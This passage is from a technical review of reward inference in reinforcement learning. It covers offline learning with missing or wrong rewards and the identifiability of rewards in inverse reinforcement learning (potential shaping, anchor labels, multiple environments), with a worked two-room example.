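| All data, zeros, favouring promising pairs | 71% |
| All data, true rewards | 59% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that learned rewards hurt performance because training steers the policy towards state-action pairs whose rewards are too high. TRAIN's averages can be too high, especially for events worse than any in the labelled data. Using zeros instead avoids this problem if zero is the lowest possible reward.

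The two sets of results are compatible. When a task rewards only success, most missing rewards are zero. Qu and colleagues used Meta-World's usual rewards, which reward partial progress throughout an episode, so filling in zero is often wrong. They also had far more labels. However, they didn't test the simplest way of using those labels, which is to train an ordinary neural network on the labelled pairs alone and use it to predict the missing rewards. With 100,000 correct labels or more, such a network might do well, and the comparison would show how much the graph adds.

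One of Yu and colleagues' results is hard to explain as reward inference. They trained a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, to move forward without falling. Only 10,000 steps of random movement had reward labels. They gave a reward of zero to all million steps of expert hopping, which was wrong for most of them. The resulting policy scored 95.9, compared with 9.6 from the labelled data alone and 102.8 with true rewards throughout.

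### Good policies from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied this effect systematically in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced all the rewards in a log with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They then trained about 16,000 policies on the resulting data, using five offline algorithms.

Trained on a log of mediocre hopping, an algorithm called ATAC scored 85 with the true rewards, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. It scored 94 when all rewards were set to zero, 92 with random rewards and 92 with negated rewards. Cloning the logged behaviour scored 53. The negated rewards penalise the hopper for moving forward and staying upright, so the policy can't have learned to hop by maximising them.

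Li and colleagues attribute these results to pessimism in the algorithm together with a helpful pattern in the log. Because an offline agent can't experiment, many offline algorithms are designed to treat unfamiliar actions as likely to turn out badly. The agent therefore prefers behaviour that keeps it in familiar situations for a long time. A run in the hopper log ends when the robot falls, so the only way to stay in familiar situations for long is to keep hopping.

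According to the paper's analysis, the algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem. Let c(s, a) be 1 if the state-action pair (s, a) is outside the data and 0 otherwise. The problem is to find the policy with the highest return under the given labels, among policies whose expected discounted sum of c is zero. If all such policies are good under the true reward, the solution is good whatever the labels are.

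In the two-room world, where only staying in B earns a reward, a pessimistic learner can follow the best policy even when the rewards are negated, so that every reward it sees is zero or negative. Suppose the log contains only (A, go) and (B, stay), and the learner assigns a value of −100 to any pair it hasn't seen. Staying in B forever is worth −10 and leaving is worth −100, so the learner stays. It also goes from A to B, because the log contains no other action in A.

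If the log also contains (A, stay), then under the negated rewards staying in A forever is worth 0 and going to B is worth −9, so the agent stays in A and earns a true return of zero. The agent now has two ways to stay within the log, and it needs correct rewards to choose the better one.

When the logs mixed many kinds of behaviour, policies trained on wrong rewards generally performed worse than those trained on true ones. They also performed worse on the half-cheetah, a running robot whose runs all last 1,000 steps however badly it moves. On a log of mixed mediocre and expert running, ATAC scored 92 with true rewards and 41–46 with the three wrong ones, while cloning scored 68.

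### Wrong rewards on Meta-World

Li and colleagues also ran tests on 15 Meta-World tasks, including several from TRAIN's tests. Each log had 110 runs, ten from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with random noise added to its actions. They measured how often the learned policies, including those trained with ATAC, succeeded with new goals.

| Task | Cloning | True rewards | Zeros | Negated rewards |
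|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg-insert-side | 58% | 82% | 88% | 92% |
| Hand-insert | 39% | 80% | 36% | 61% |
| Door-lock | 96% | 100% | 98% | 62% |
| Box-close | 57% | 20% | 50% | 53% |
| Average of all 15 tasks | 71% | 73% | 72% | 71% |

The averages are almost identical, although the rewards in the last column are the opposite of the true ones. Results on individual tasks differ more. True rewards clearly helped on hand-insert, but on box-close they led to the worst policy of the four. So a poor policy isn't good evidence of wrong rewards either. The learner can fail for other reasons, and Li and colleagues mention overfitting and the difficulty of planning over long tasks.

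The choice of algorithm also matters. IQL, like CRR, imitates logged actions and gives more weight to those with a high estimated advantage. Misleading rewards can harm this type of algorithm more than useless ones. IQL's average success rate was 69% with true rewards, 70% with zero rewards and 56% with negated rewards. On peg-insert-side, it fell from 60% with true rewards to 11% with negated ones.

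These figures don't apply directly to TRAIN's tests. Li and colleagues ended each successful run at the goal and marked its last state as final, so an algorithm treats it as a state where the agent can stay forever. Failed runs simply timed out. This gave success the same advantage in the log that staying upright has for the hopper. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary Meta-World data generally lack this advantage, because successful and failed runs all last 500 steps. Qu and colleagues don't report adding such markers, so training on wrong rewards may have worked less well with their logs.

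### The missing controls

Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as true ones, to show how much it learns from the rewards and how much from the log. They didn't test CRR, the learner TRAIN uses, and Qu and colleagues report no such runs for it, so we don't know how wrong rewards would affect CRR on TRAIN's logs.

Cloning can partly substitute for the missing run with zero rewards. If every reward is zero, every estimated advantage should be close to zero, and a common version of CRR then gives all logged actions about the same weight, which amounts to cloning. There is no similar substitute for runs with random or negated rewards. If CRR earned about 4,500 on door-close with negated rewards, TRAIN's 4,512 would not be evidence that its rewards are good. On stick-pull, CRR seems unlikely to do well regardless of the rewards, because two other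 sets of rewards produced poor policies from the same log.

The experiments also don't include a run with the true reward on every pair, so there is no ceiling to compare TRAIN's scores with. Its score of 4,128 on stick-pull would be excellent if true rewards gave 4,200, but would leave room for improvement if they gave 4,900. Yu and colleagues included this comparison in their tests.

Li and colleagues propose a measure of how much a log helps a learner regardless of the rewards. It is an estimate of the best possible return, divided by the gap between that return and the worst result from the three kinds of wrong reward. If the best possible score is 100, the mediocre hopper log gets 100/(100 − 91.5) ≈ 12 with ATAC, and the mixed half-cheetah log gets 100/(100 − 41) ≈ 1.7. Calculating the measure for CRR would show which of TRAIN's 46 tasks require good rewards for a high score.

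Even a complete set of control experiments couldn't show whether TRAIN recovered the reward or something closer to the advantage, since both can lead to the same best policy. One test would be to change the environment, for example by swapping the effects of some actions, and train a new policy on the inferred rewards. Another would be to compare the inferred rewards directly with people's judgements.

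Recent work on robot videos has moved towards direct checks, such as Tian and colleagues' comparison of predicted and human rankings, which didn't require training a policy. TRAIN's published results include no comparable test with human labels.

Because the log can determine so much of the policy, editing the log is sometimes an alternative to inferring rewards. Li and colleagues removed every unsafe transition from 16 logs of simulated robots and then ran ordinary offline algorithms. One of these algorithms, ATAC, stayed within the safety limit on nine of the 16 logs, but this approach requires identifying the unsafe transitions first. Li and colleagues also warn that if a log is biased against what the user wants, for example by reflecting gender or racial bias, relabelling it with a different reward may not easily correct the policy.

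## What demonstrations reveal about a reward

A good policy is weak evidence about the rewards that produced it, but inverse reinforcement learning has to rely on such evidence. Its main methods differ in whether they assume the demonstrator is perfect or makes mistakes.

### Assuming a perfect demonstrator

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described every reward function for which a demonstrator's known policy is optimal. These are the functions under which she could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to her policy.

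In the two-room world, she goes when in A and stays when in B. Staying in B forever is worth 10 × r(B, stay), and starting from A is worth r(A, go) + 9 × r(B, stay). Her policy is therefore optimal if

r(A, stay) ≤ 0.1 × r(A, go) + 0.9 × r(B, stay)

r(B, go) ≤ 1.9 × r(B, stay) − 0.9 × r(A, go)

The first inequality means she can't gain by waiting in A, and the second that she can't gain by leaving B. Many choices of the four unknown rewards satisfy both. For example, if all four are zero, both inequalities reduce to 0 ≤ 0. Rewards of zero make all policies equally good in any world, so they fit any behaviour.

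Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the demonstrated policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, put this problem into a form that standard software can solve. For each state, the method takes the value of the next state under the demonstrator's action and subtracts the value of the next state under the best alternative. It adds up these gaps and subtracts a penalty, a weight w times the total size of the rewards. It also needs a limit on the rewards, because doubling them all would double the gaps.

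In this version, the reward depends only on the state. The gap in each of the two rooms is then r(B) − r(A), so the method maximises

2 × (r(B) − r(A)) − w × (|r(A)| + |r(B)|)

If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the answer is 1 for B and −1 for A when w is below 2, and zero for both when w is above 2. A reward of 1 for B and 0 for A would explain the behaviour equally well, but it is never the only answer. The margin is a reasonable tie-breaker, though nothing in the demonstrations supports it.

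The method can still work well. When Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker gave it the best policy for a grid of 256 squares, the recovered rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true ones, where 1 would mean they were proportional. The best policy for the recovered rewards chose the same action as the true best policy in 94% of the squares.

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the kerb. If an agent accumulates the same discounted amount of each feature as the expert, it earns the same return whatever the weights are. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, notes that matching these amounts is enough to imitate the expert but doesn't determine the weights.

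### Assuming a noisy demonstrator

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and they sometimes care about things the features leave out. If their behaviour is inconsistent enough, for example because they pursue conflicting subgoals in turn, the margin method is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere.

Maximum-entropy IRL instead assumes that the demonstrator can take any action but takes better ones more often:

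π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / (the sum of exp(Q(s, a′)/λ) over all actions a′)

The number λ sets how random she is. Q takes her future randomness into account:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of V(s′))

V(s) = λ × log(the sum of exp(Q(s, a)/λ) over all actions a)

V is a smoothed version of the largest Q in the state, and approaches it as λ shrinks to zero.

Two different assumptions about the demonstrator can justify this formula. The first is that she maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of her choices, which measures how evenly she spreads them over the actions. The second, which comes from economics, is that she always picks the best action, but each action also carries a random bonus that only she can see. Kang proves that both give the same choice probabilities when the bonuses follow a particular bell-like distribution, so no one could tell from a record of states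 and actions which assumption is correct.

With λ = 1, a demonstrator in the two-room world goes to B from A 67% of the time and stays in B 84% of the time. These percentages rule out two reward functions that a perfect demonstrator's choices could not. A reward of zero everywhere would make the demonstrator choose each action half the time. The rival reward function from the introduction, which also gives a reward of 1 for "go" in A, would make both percentages 73%.

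The size of the rewards is harder to infer. With λ = 1, a reward of 100 would make her stay in B almost every time, but with λ = 100 it would produce exactly the same behaviour as a reward of 1 with λ = 1. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, points out that choices can reveal only the ratio of the reward's scale to the noise.

An algorithm fits the model by comparing how much of each feature the demonstrator accumulates with how much the model predicts. Suppose the only feature is staying in B. Over a long record, the demonstrator above stays in B on about 68% of her steps, while a model that gives this feature no weight predicts 25%. The algorithm raises the weight until the model also predicts about 68%.

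An analyst can learn from the demonstrator's mistakes only if they occur. With λ = 0.1, the demonstrator waits in A about once in 8,100 visits and leaves B about once in 180 million. A realistic record would contain no departures from B, so the analyst would learn that leaving is bad but not how bad it is.

### What a perfectly known policy leaves open

With unlimited demonstrations, an analyst can learn the exact choice probabilities. Even if he also knows γ, λ and the transition probabilities, many reward functions fit those choices, and any two of them differ by potential shaping.

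To apply potential shaping, assign a number Φ(s), called the potential, to each state. The new reward is

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of Φ(s′)) − Φ(s)

This adds the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the current one. Over a whole course of action from s₀ to s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

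Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The return from a given state therefore changes by the same amount whatever the agent does, and the best action doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every Markov decision process.

Shaping doesn't change a noisy demonstrator's choices either. It subtracts Φ(s) from Q(s, a) for every action in state s, which multiplies the numerator and denominator of π(a | s) by the same factor, exp(−Φ(s)/λ), which cancels.

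No other change to the reward leaves a noisy demonstrator's policy the same. To see why, take the logarithm of her choice probabilities:

λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of V(s′)) − V(s)

and rearrange it to give the reward:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (the expected value of V(s′))

Now suppose that two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, produce the same policy, with values V₁ and V₂. The term λ log π(a | s) is the same for both, so subtracting one equation from the other gives

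r₂(s, a) − r₁(s, a) = γ × (the expected value of V₁(s′) − V₂(s′)) − (V₁(s) − V₂(s))

This is potential shaping with Φ = V₁ − V₂.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) and also showed that V can assign any number to each state. For each choice of V, the rearranged equation gives exactly one reward function with those values and the observed policy. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with essentially the same result in 2002.

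With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The policy gives only k − 1 independent probabilities per state, because a state's probabilities must add up to 1, so n numbers remain undetermined. In a world with 1,000 states and ten actions, even a perfectly known policy leaves 1,000 of the reward's 10,000 dimensions undetermined.

In the two-room world, two of the four dimensions are open. One of them is a constant added to every reward, which makes no difference when the task never ends. The choices do determine one combination of the rewards, apart from λ:

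r(A, stay) − r(A, go) + r(B, stay) − r(B, go)

This equals λ times the log-odds of staying in B minus the log-odds of going from A. With λ = 1, the log-odds are 1.69 and 0.69, so the difference is 1, as expected.

### When the controls change

Let the potential be 0 in A and 10 in B. Shaping the true reward gives the following.

| Pair | True reward | Plus 0.9 × next potential | Minus current potential | Altered reward |
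|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, go | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| B, stay | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| B, go | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The two reward functions describe different motives. Under the true one, the demonstrator enjoys being in B. Under the altered one, she gets a reward for entering B and a penalty for leaving, but nothing for being there. She behaves identically in both cases. Going from A to B and staying there is still the best policy, with a return of 9, while moving back and forth collects 9 and then loses a discounted 9. A noisy demonstrator with λ = 1 would still go to B 67% of the time and stay there 84%.

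Suppose someone rewires room A as in the introduction, swapping the effects of "go" and "stay". An agent with the true reward still moves to B and earns a return of 9. An agent with the altered reward gets 9 every time it presses "go", for a return of 90 if it does so forever. It therefore never leaves A and earns a true return of zero.

The action "go" had a reward of 9 only because it led to B, where the potential is 10. After the transitions change, "go" no longer leads to B, but the table still assigns it a reward of 9.

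Some of the reward functions that fit the demonstrations would still produce the same behavior after this change. Let p be the potential in B minus the potential in A. Calculating the returns shows that the agent still goes to B and stays there if p is between about −2.35 and 0.91. If p is higher, it presses "go" in A forever. If p is lower, it moves back and forth between the rooms, collecting a reward each time it leaves B. The demonstrations contain no information about p, so they can't show whether the inferred reward is safe to transfer.

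Economists had a practical reason to infer rewards from behaviour before machine learning researchers did. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when government policy changes. A pattern that fits past choices may therefore fail to predict the effect of a new policy. To predict that effect, economists need to know the payoffs people face.

Even if the reward can depend on the next state, the demonstrations don't determine what the agent should do after the rewiring. The altered reward would then give 9 for moving from A to B by any button, and the agent would press "stay" after the rewiring. But nobody in the original world ever pressed "go" in A and remained there, so the demonstrations don't constrain the reward for that event. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if rewards depend on the next state and the transition probabilities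 change for every state-action pair, data from the old world are compatible with any policy being best in the new one. Labels also leave the reward for pressing "go" and staying in A undetermined, because someone who scores (A, go) in the original world only ever sees it lead to B.

### Other data and other uses

Skalse and colleagues worked out what ambiguity remains for several kinds of data. Their results below are for rewards of the form r(s, a), ignoring pairs that the data never reach.

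| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that would leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Choices of a perfect demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| Choices of a noisy demonstrator | Potential shaping |
| Returns of whole episodes | Potential shaping with a potential of 0 in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
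| Returns of fragments of any length | None |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | None |

The perfect demonstrator is assumed to sometimes take each action that is tied for best. Without this assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would fit her behaviour in the two-room world. The assumption rules that reward out because all actions would be tied, so she would sometimes wait in A.

A noisy demonstrator reveals more than a perfect one because the model assumes that her error rate depends on the stakes, so how often she errs shows how much each action matters. If she made mistakes at a fixed rate, they would add no information. Real people don't follow the model's formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues warn that a source can look less ambiguous simply because the analyst has made less realistic assumptions about it.

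Scoring whole episodes doesn't necessarily help. If every episode starts in A and never ends, the altered reward gives each one the same return as the true reward, because the potential in A is 0. An episode that starts in B would show the difference, since staying there forever returns 10 under the true reward and 0 under the altered one. Scoring short fragments would also show it, because a fragment can be a single step, and the score of a single step is a reward label.

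Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Potential shaping is harmless when the reward is used to train a policy in the original world, but it can mislead an engineer who uses the reward to choose where the agent starts. Under the true reward, starting in room B is worth 10 and starting in room A is worth 9. Under the altered reward, A is still worth 9 but B is worth 0, so the engineer would choose the wrong room. A third use is training a policy for the world with the rewired controls, where the altered reward produces the worst possible policy.

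### Picking one reward from many

Much recent theory concerns what an algorithm can still estimate despite the ambiguity from potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to continuous states and actions, such as joint angles and torques. It also shows that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so ten times as many demonstrations should cut the squared error to about a tenth.

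For this rate, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure error by giving more importance to errors in the weights that have a larger effect on how well the model fits the behaviour. An error that amounts to potential shaping doesn't affect the fit, so it counts as zero. More demonstrations quickly improve the estimate of the part of the reward that behaviour reveals, but leave the rest as uncertain as before.

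Demonstrations leave more of the reward undetermined if it can change over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the potential can take a different value for each state at each step. With 100 states and 50 steps, 5,000 values are undetermined.

An algorithm that must output a single reward function therefore needs a rule for choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds a normalisation that only one of the reward functions that fit the demonstrations satisfies. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the expert's policy, then selects the reward with a least-squares criterion. Such rules define the estimation target precisely enough to prove how fast an algorithm approaches it, but the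 target may not be the demonstrator's actual reward.

A simple rule of this kind is to choose the reward function with the smallest sum of squares. In the two-room world it gives −0.25 for (A, stay), −0.22 for (A, go), 0.75 for (B, stay) and −0.28 for (B, go). These are close to the true rewards with 0.25 subtracted from each, and an agent that used them after the rewiring would correctly go to B. But if the demonstrator were actually pursuing the altered reward, the rule would return the same four numbers, and the agent would still go to B when she would want it to press "go" in A forever.

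Adversarial IRL, a popular method from 2017, tries to learn which part of the reward is shaping. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from those of an agent, while the agent learns to produce steps that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. The classifier's score has the form

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g is meant to be the reward and h the potential. Kang shows that if training succeeds completely and the transitions are deterministic, the total score equals log π(a | s), the logarithm of the expert's choice probability. This is the demonstrator's advantage under the noisy model, and anyone who knew her policy could have computed it without a classifier.

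Separating the score into g and h also requires a true reward that depends only on the state, deterministic transitions, sufficiently connected states, and training that reaches an exact equilibrium. The two-room world fails the first condition. If the reward depended only on the room, the demonstrator would be equally likely to choose B from either room, but she chooses it 67% of the time from A and 84% of the time from B.

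Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's results also show that IRL may add little to behaviour cloning. If the candidate rewards are the logarithms of all the policies an imitator might consider, IRL is equivalent to behaviour cloning by maximum likelihood. IRL can improve on cloning when the analyst knows something about the reward, for example that it depends on only a few features.

### Demonstrations compared with labels

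Unlike labels of immediate reward, demonstrations reflect long-term consequences. A physician who starts an unpleasant treatment weighs the patient's discomfort today against their health next year. Her choice is some evidence of how she trades one off against the other, even if nobody has scored either. Someone who labels immediate rewards must also label the later benefits, or use a method that infers them, before a learner can determine why the treatment was worthwhile.

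To interpret a person's choice, the analyst needs to know what the person believed and which options they had. A lorry driver who avoids a bridge because it is closed to lorries will appear to dislike the bridge if the record doesn't mention the closure. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward can include the effects of constraints and beliefs in this way.

A correct reward label doesn't depend on a model of how anyone chooses. Whatever the demonstrator did, the label "(A, go): 0" contradicts the altered reward, which gives that pair a 9. But the label gives the reward for only that pair, so the others still have to be inferred.

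The remaining errors also differ in size. Suppose only the two "stay" pairs have labels, 0 in A and 1 in B. TRAIN would give (A, go) and (B, go) rewards between 0 and 1. After the rewiring, an agent would still go to B and stay there as long as the inferred reward for (A, go) was below 0.9. The reward inferred from demonstrations for (A, go) has no upper limit, because the potential in B can be arbitrarily large.

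That limit becomes a weakness if leaving B does serious damage and has a true reward of −10. A noisy demonstrator with λ = 1 would leave B about once in 95,000 visits instead of about once in six. The combination of rewards that her choices determine would be 11, but it can't exceed 2 if all four rewards are between 0 and 1. A long enough record of her behaviour would therefore show that at least one reward lies outside the range of the labels, though not which one.

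## Combining labels, demonstrations and graphs

Demonstrations leave one number per state undetermined, the potential, which labels can supply. If someone labels one action in every state, the demonstrator's choices determine the rewards of all the other actions. In a world with 1,000 states and ten actions, this can reduce the number of labels needed from 10,000 to 1,000.

### One label per state

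Suppose an analyst has an endless record of the noisy demonstrator's behaviour in the two-room world and has fitted the altered reward to it: 0 for (A, stay), 9 for (A, go), 0 for (B, stay) and −10 for (B, go). Someone then labels (A, stay) as 0 and (B, stay) as 1.

The fitted reward must equal the true one plus shaping by some potential Φ. Staying leads back to the same room, so for these two pairs the shaping adds 0.9 × Φ(s) − Φ(s), or −0.1 × Φ(s). Therefore

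0 = 0 − 0.1 × Φ(A)

0 = 1 − 0.1 × Φ(B)

and the potentials are 0 in A and 10 in B. Removing the shaping from the other two pairs gives

(A, go): 9 − 0.9 × 10 + 0 = 0

(B, go): −10 − 0.9 × 0 + 10 = 0

These are the true rewards, although nobody labelled either pair.

The labelled action is called the anchor action. Write a₀ for it and r̂ for the fitted reward. Every state then contributes one equation:

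Φ(s) − γ × (the expected value of Φ(s′) after a₀) = r(s, a₀) − r̂(s, a₀)

There are as many equations as unknown potentials. In matrix form they are (I − γT₀)Φ = d, where T₀ contains the transition probabilities under the anchor action and d contains the differences between the labels and the fitted rewards. Each row of γT₀ sums to γ, which is less than 1, so the system has exactly one solution. TRAIN's equations have a unique solution for the same reason, but their matrix contains weights between similar pairs instead of discounted transition probabilities.

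The analyst doesn't need a fitted reward to start from. econirl's *Identification and Anchors*, a page of software documentation, gives a proof that works directly from the choice probabilities. It solves for the demonstrator's values:

V(s) = r(s, a₀) + γ × (the expected value of V(s′) after a₀) − λ log π(a₀ | s)

With λ = 1, the demonstrator stays 33.5% of the time in A and 84.4% of the time in B. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 1.094 and 0.170, so V(A) = 1.094/0.1 = 10.94 and V(B) = 1.170/0.1 = 11.70. The formula for the reward in terms of the policy and the values again gives (A, go) a reward of −0.41 + 10.94 − 0.9 × 11.70 = 0.

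The anchor can be a different action in each state, or an average over actions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) requires only the average reward in each state under some reference policy. In the two-room world, knowing that the rewards of the two actions average 0 in A and 0.5 in B would be enough to recover all four rewards, even without a score for any single action.

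### Anchors that nobody labelled

Economists often assume the anchor instead of getting it from an annotator. For example, a firm that stays out of a market earns nothing there, so the reward for staying out is 0 in every state. In *Deep PQR*, Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020) combined this assumption with neural networks that estimate the policy, then the Q-function, then the reward. They proved that the method recovers the true reward exactly if the transitions and the policy are known, and bounded its error when the transitions must be estimated. They applied it to airlines' decisions to enter markets.

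The reward for doing nothing isn't always 0. For example, a patient in pain stays in pain while the doctor waits. In the two-room world, an analyst who assumes that staying has a reward of 0 in both rooms gets exactly the altered reward. An agent trained on it after the rewiring never leaves A. The analyst can't detect the mistake from the demonstrations, because the altered reward fits them perfectly. econirl warns that an anchor is an assumption that choices can't prove.

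Small labelling errors can do the same damage. Suppose an annotator labels (B, stay) 0.9 instead of 1. The inferred value of B is too low by 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, which makes the reward for (A, go) 0.9 and the reward for (B, go) −1. After the rewiring, pressing "go" in A forever returns 9 and moving to B returns 8.1, so the agent stays in A. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same error would lower the inferred value of B by 10.

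The problem comes from errors that differ between states. An annotator who is equally generous everywhere might add 0.1 to both labels, which adds 0.1 to all four rewards and makes no difference when the task never ends. Labelling every pair directly avoids the multiplication but requires many more labels.

If an annotator has labelled the anchor action in only a tenth of the states, a method like TRAIN could use a similarity graph to infer the anchor rewards in the rest, and the demonstrations could then determine the rewards of the other actions. But TRAIN underestimates the highest rewards and overestimates the lowest, and calculating the other rewards from its estimates can amplify these errors, which limits how much the graph can help.

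### What the analyst must know

The calculation needs the demonstrator's discount factor and the transition probabilities she expected, which may differ from the real ones. If she discounts at 0.9 and the analyst assumes 0.5, the same two correct labels give 0.61 for (A, go) and −0.61 for (B, go). The analyst underestimates how much she cares about future rewards in B, and so explains her move to B by assuming she enjoys the move itself.

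Her choices depend only on the ratio of rewards to λ, the amount of noise in those choices, so they can't determine λ on their own. In this example, one more label can determine it. The two anchor labels and the choice probabilities imply a reward of 9λ − 9 for (A, go), so a label of 0 on that pair gives λ = 1. Van der Laan and colleagues instead set λ to 1 and measure all rewards in units of the noise.

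Finally, in every state, the demonstrator must sometimes choose the anchor action and any other action whose reward the analyst wants to know. If she never waits in A, the logarithm of her probability of waiting there is minus infinity, and the equation for A is useless. Even if she does sometimes wait, too few examples are a practical problem, because Geng and colleagues estimate the anchor's Q-values only from steps where the demonstrator chose it.

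Comparing two policies in the original world requires no anchor. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probabilities can replace the reward in such a comparison. For an agent starting in A, this gives −1.94 for moving to B and staying there, and −10.94 for staying in A forever. The difference is 9, the same as under the true reward. An analyst measuring how much better one treatment policy is than another in the same hospital may therefore not need any labels. The accuracy of the comparison depends on how well the noisy model describes the doctors' choices.

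### More than one environment

Watching the same person in a second environment can replace the labels. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, or two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant.

Both work in the two-room world. After the rewiring, "stay" takes the demonstrator from A to B. She presses it 67% of the time if she has the true reward, but presses "go" almost every time if she has the altered one. Changing the discount factor also distinguishes the two rewards, without any rewiring. At 0.5, she goes from A to B 59% of the time under the true reward and 99% under the altered one, because she receives the altered reward as soon as she moves.

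*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers experimenters who can choose the environments in which they observe behaviour, such as a psychologist studying a mouse or a marketer studying visitors to a website. If they can choose any environment, a small number is enough to remove all the ambiguity that experiments can remove. If their choice is restricted, a simple greedy algorithm that picks one environment at a time reveals nearly as much as possible within a fixed budget.

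The method requires that the person's reward stays the same. Two hospitals may have different equipment, which is useful variation, but their doctors may also have different priorities. An analyst who treats the doctors as one person will then attribute differences in their priorities to the equipment.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that choices in any environment can't reveal how much a person values an exogenous variable for its own sake. Exogenous variables change in ways that the agent can't influence. For example, people's choices can't show how much they enjoy sunshine for its own sake, because those choices don't affect the weather. This doesn't matter for choosing a policy as long as nobody can control the weather. A label can provide the missing information, since people can say how much they like sunshine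 without being able to cause it.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

A single environment can be enough under a stronger assumption about the reward. If the reward depends only on the room, the demonstrator can prefer one action to another in the same room only because of where the actions lead. In a two-room world with such a reward and λ = 1, the log-odds of choosing B are 0.9 × (r(B) − r(A)) from either room. If she chooses B 71% of the time, the log-odds are 0.9, so the reward for being in B is 1 higher than the reward for being in A.

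This works only if the available actions lead to sufficiently different states. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the same condition determines whether two discount factors are enough.

Unlike an anchor, this assumption can conflict with the data. It conflicts with the original demonstrator's data because that demonstrator chooses B more often from B than from A.

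### Deadlines and changing rewards

A deadline can also help, because a demonstrator who knows which step is her last considers only the immediate rewards on that step. Under the true reward with λ = 1, she goes from A half the time on her last step, because both actions give a reward of 0. Under the altered reward, she goes almost every time, because going gives 9.

One step earlier, she leaves A 64% of the time under the true reward, which shows that she expects more from a final step in B than from one in A. The last two steps determine all four rewards up to a constant. Potential shaping would normally prevent this, but over T steps the terms it adds sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first of these terms depends on where she ends up, so shaping can change her choices.

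This assumes that her reward stays the same. If it can change at every step, so can the potential, and the ambiguity returns. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* deals with this by favouring simple explanations, such as the reward that changes the fewest times. To find it, the algorithm works backwards from the last step, finds the longest stretch that one unchanging reward could explain, and then starts a new stretch. The paper proves that this gives the fewest possible changes and that the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

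Another version assumes that the rewards at all steps are mixtures of a few unknown features, and looks for the smallest number of features that fits. This problem is harder, and the paper solves it approximately. Both versions are called sparsity or rank priors. They narrow the candidates without more data, but people's preferences may change more often than in the simplest explanation. Labels are one way to check whether they do.

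### Graphs of similarity and graphs of transitions

Many methods for inferring rewards use graphs, but the links mean different things in different methods. In TRAIN, the links represent similarity and reduce the number of labels needed to give every logged pair a reward. TRAIN doesn't use the demonstrator's choice of one action over another, which is the evidence that the anchor method uses.

In other graphs, a link means that one pair can follow another. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) uses such a graph to test whether demonstrations with a deadline can determine a reward up to a constant. The test needs only the layout of the world, without any demonstrations.

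Kim and colleagues prove that when every state-action pair can be reached from every other, the demonstrations suffice if the lengths of all the loops in the graph have no common divisor greater than 1 and the deadline is far enough away. A single pair that can follow itself always satisfies the condition on loops, because it forms a loop of length 1. The graph of the two-room world has four nodes, one for each pair, and (A, go), for example, links to both pairs in B. It meets the conditions on reachability and loops, because every pair can be reached from every other and (A, stay) can follow itself.

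Now suppose that staying is impossible, and each room has two doors that both lead to the other room. Every loop then has an even length, so the world fails the test. A demonstrator who starts in A alternates between the rooms whichever doors she uses, so adding 5 to both rewards in A changes the return of every possible route by the same amount. Her record may show which door she likes better in each room, but not which room she prefers.

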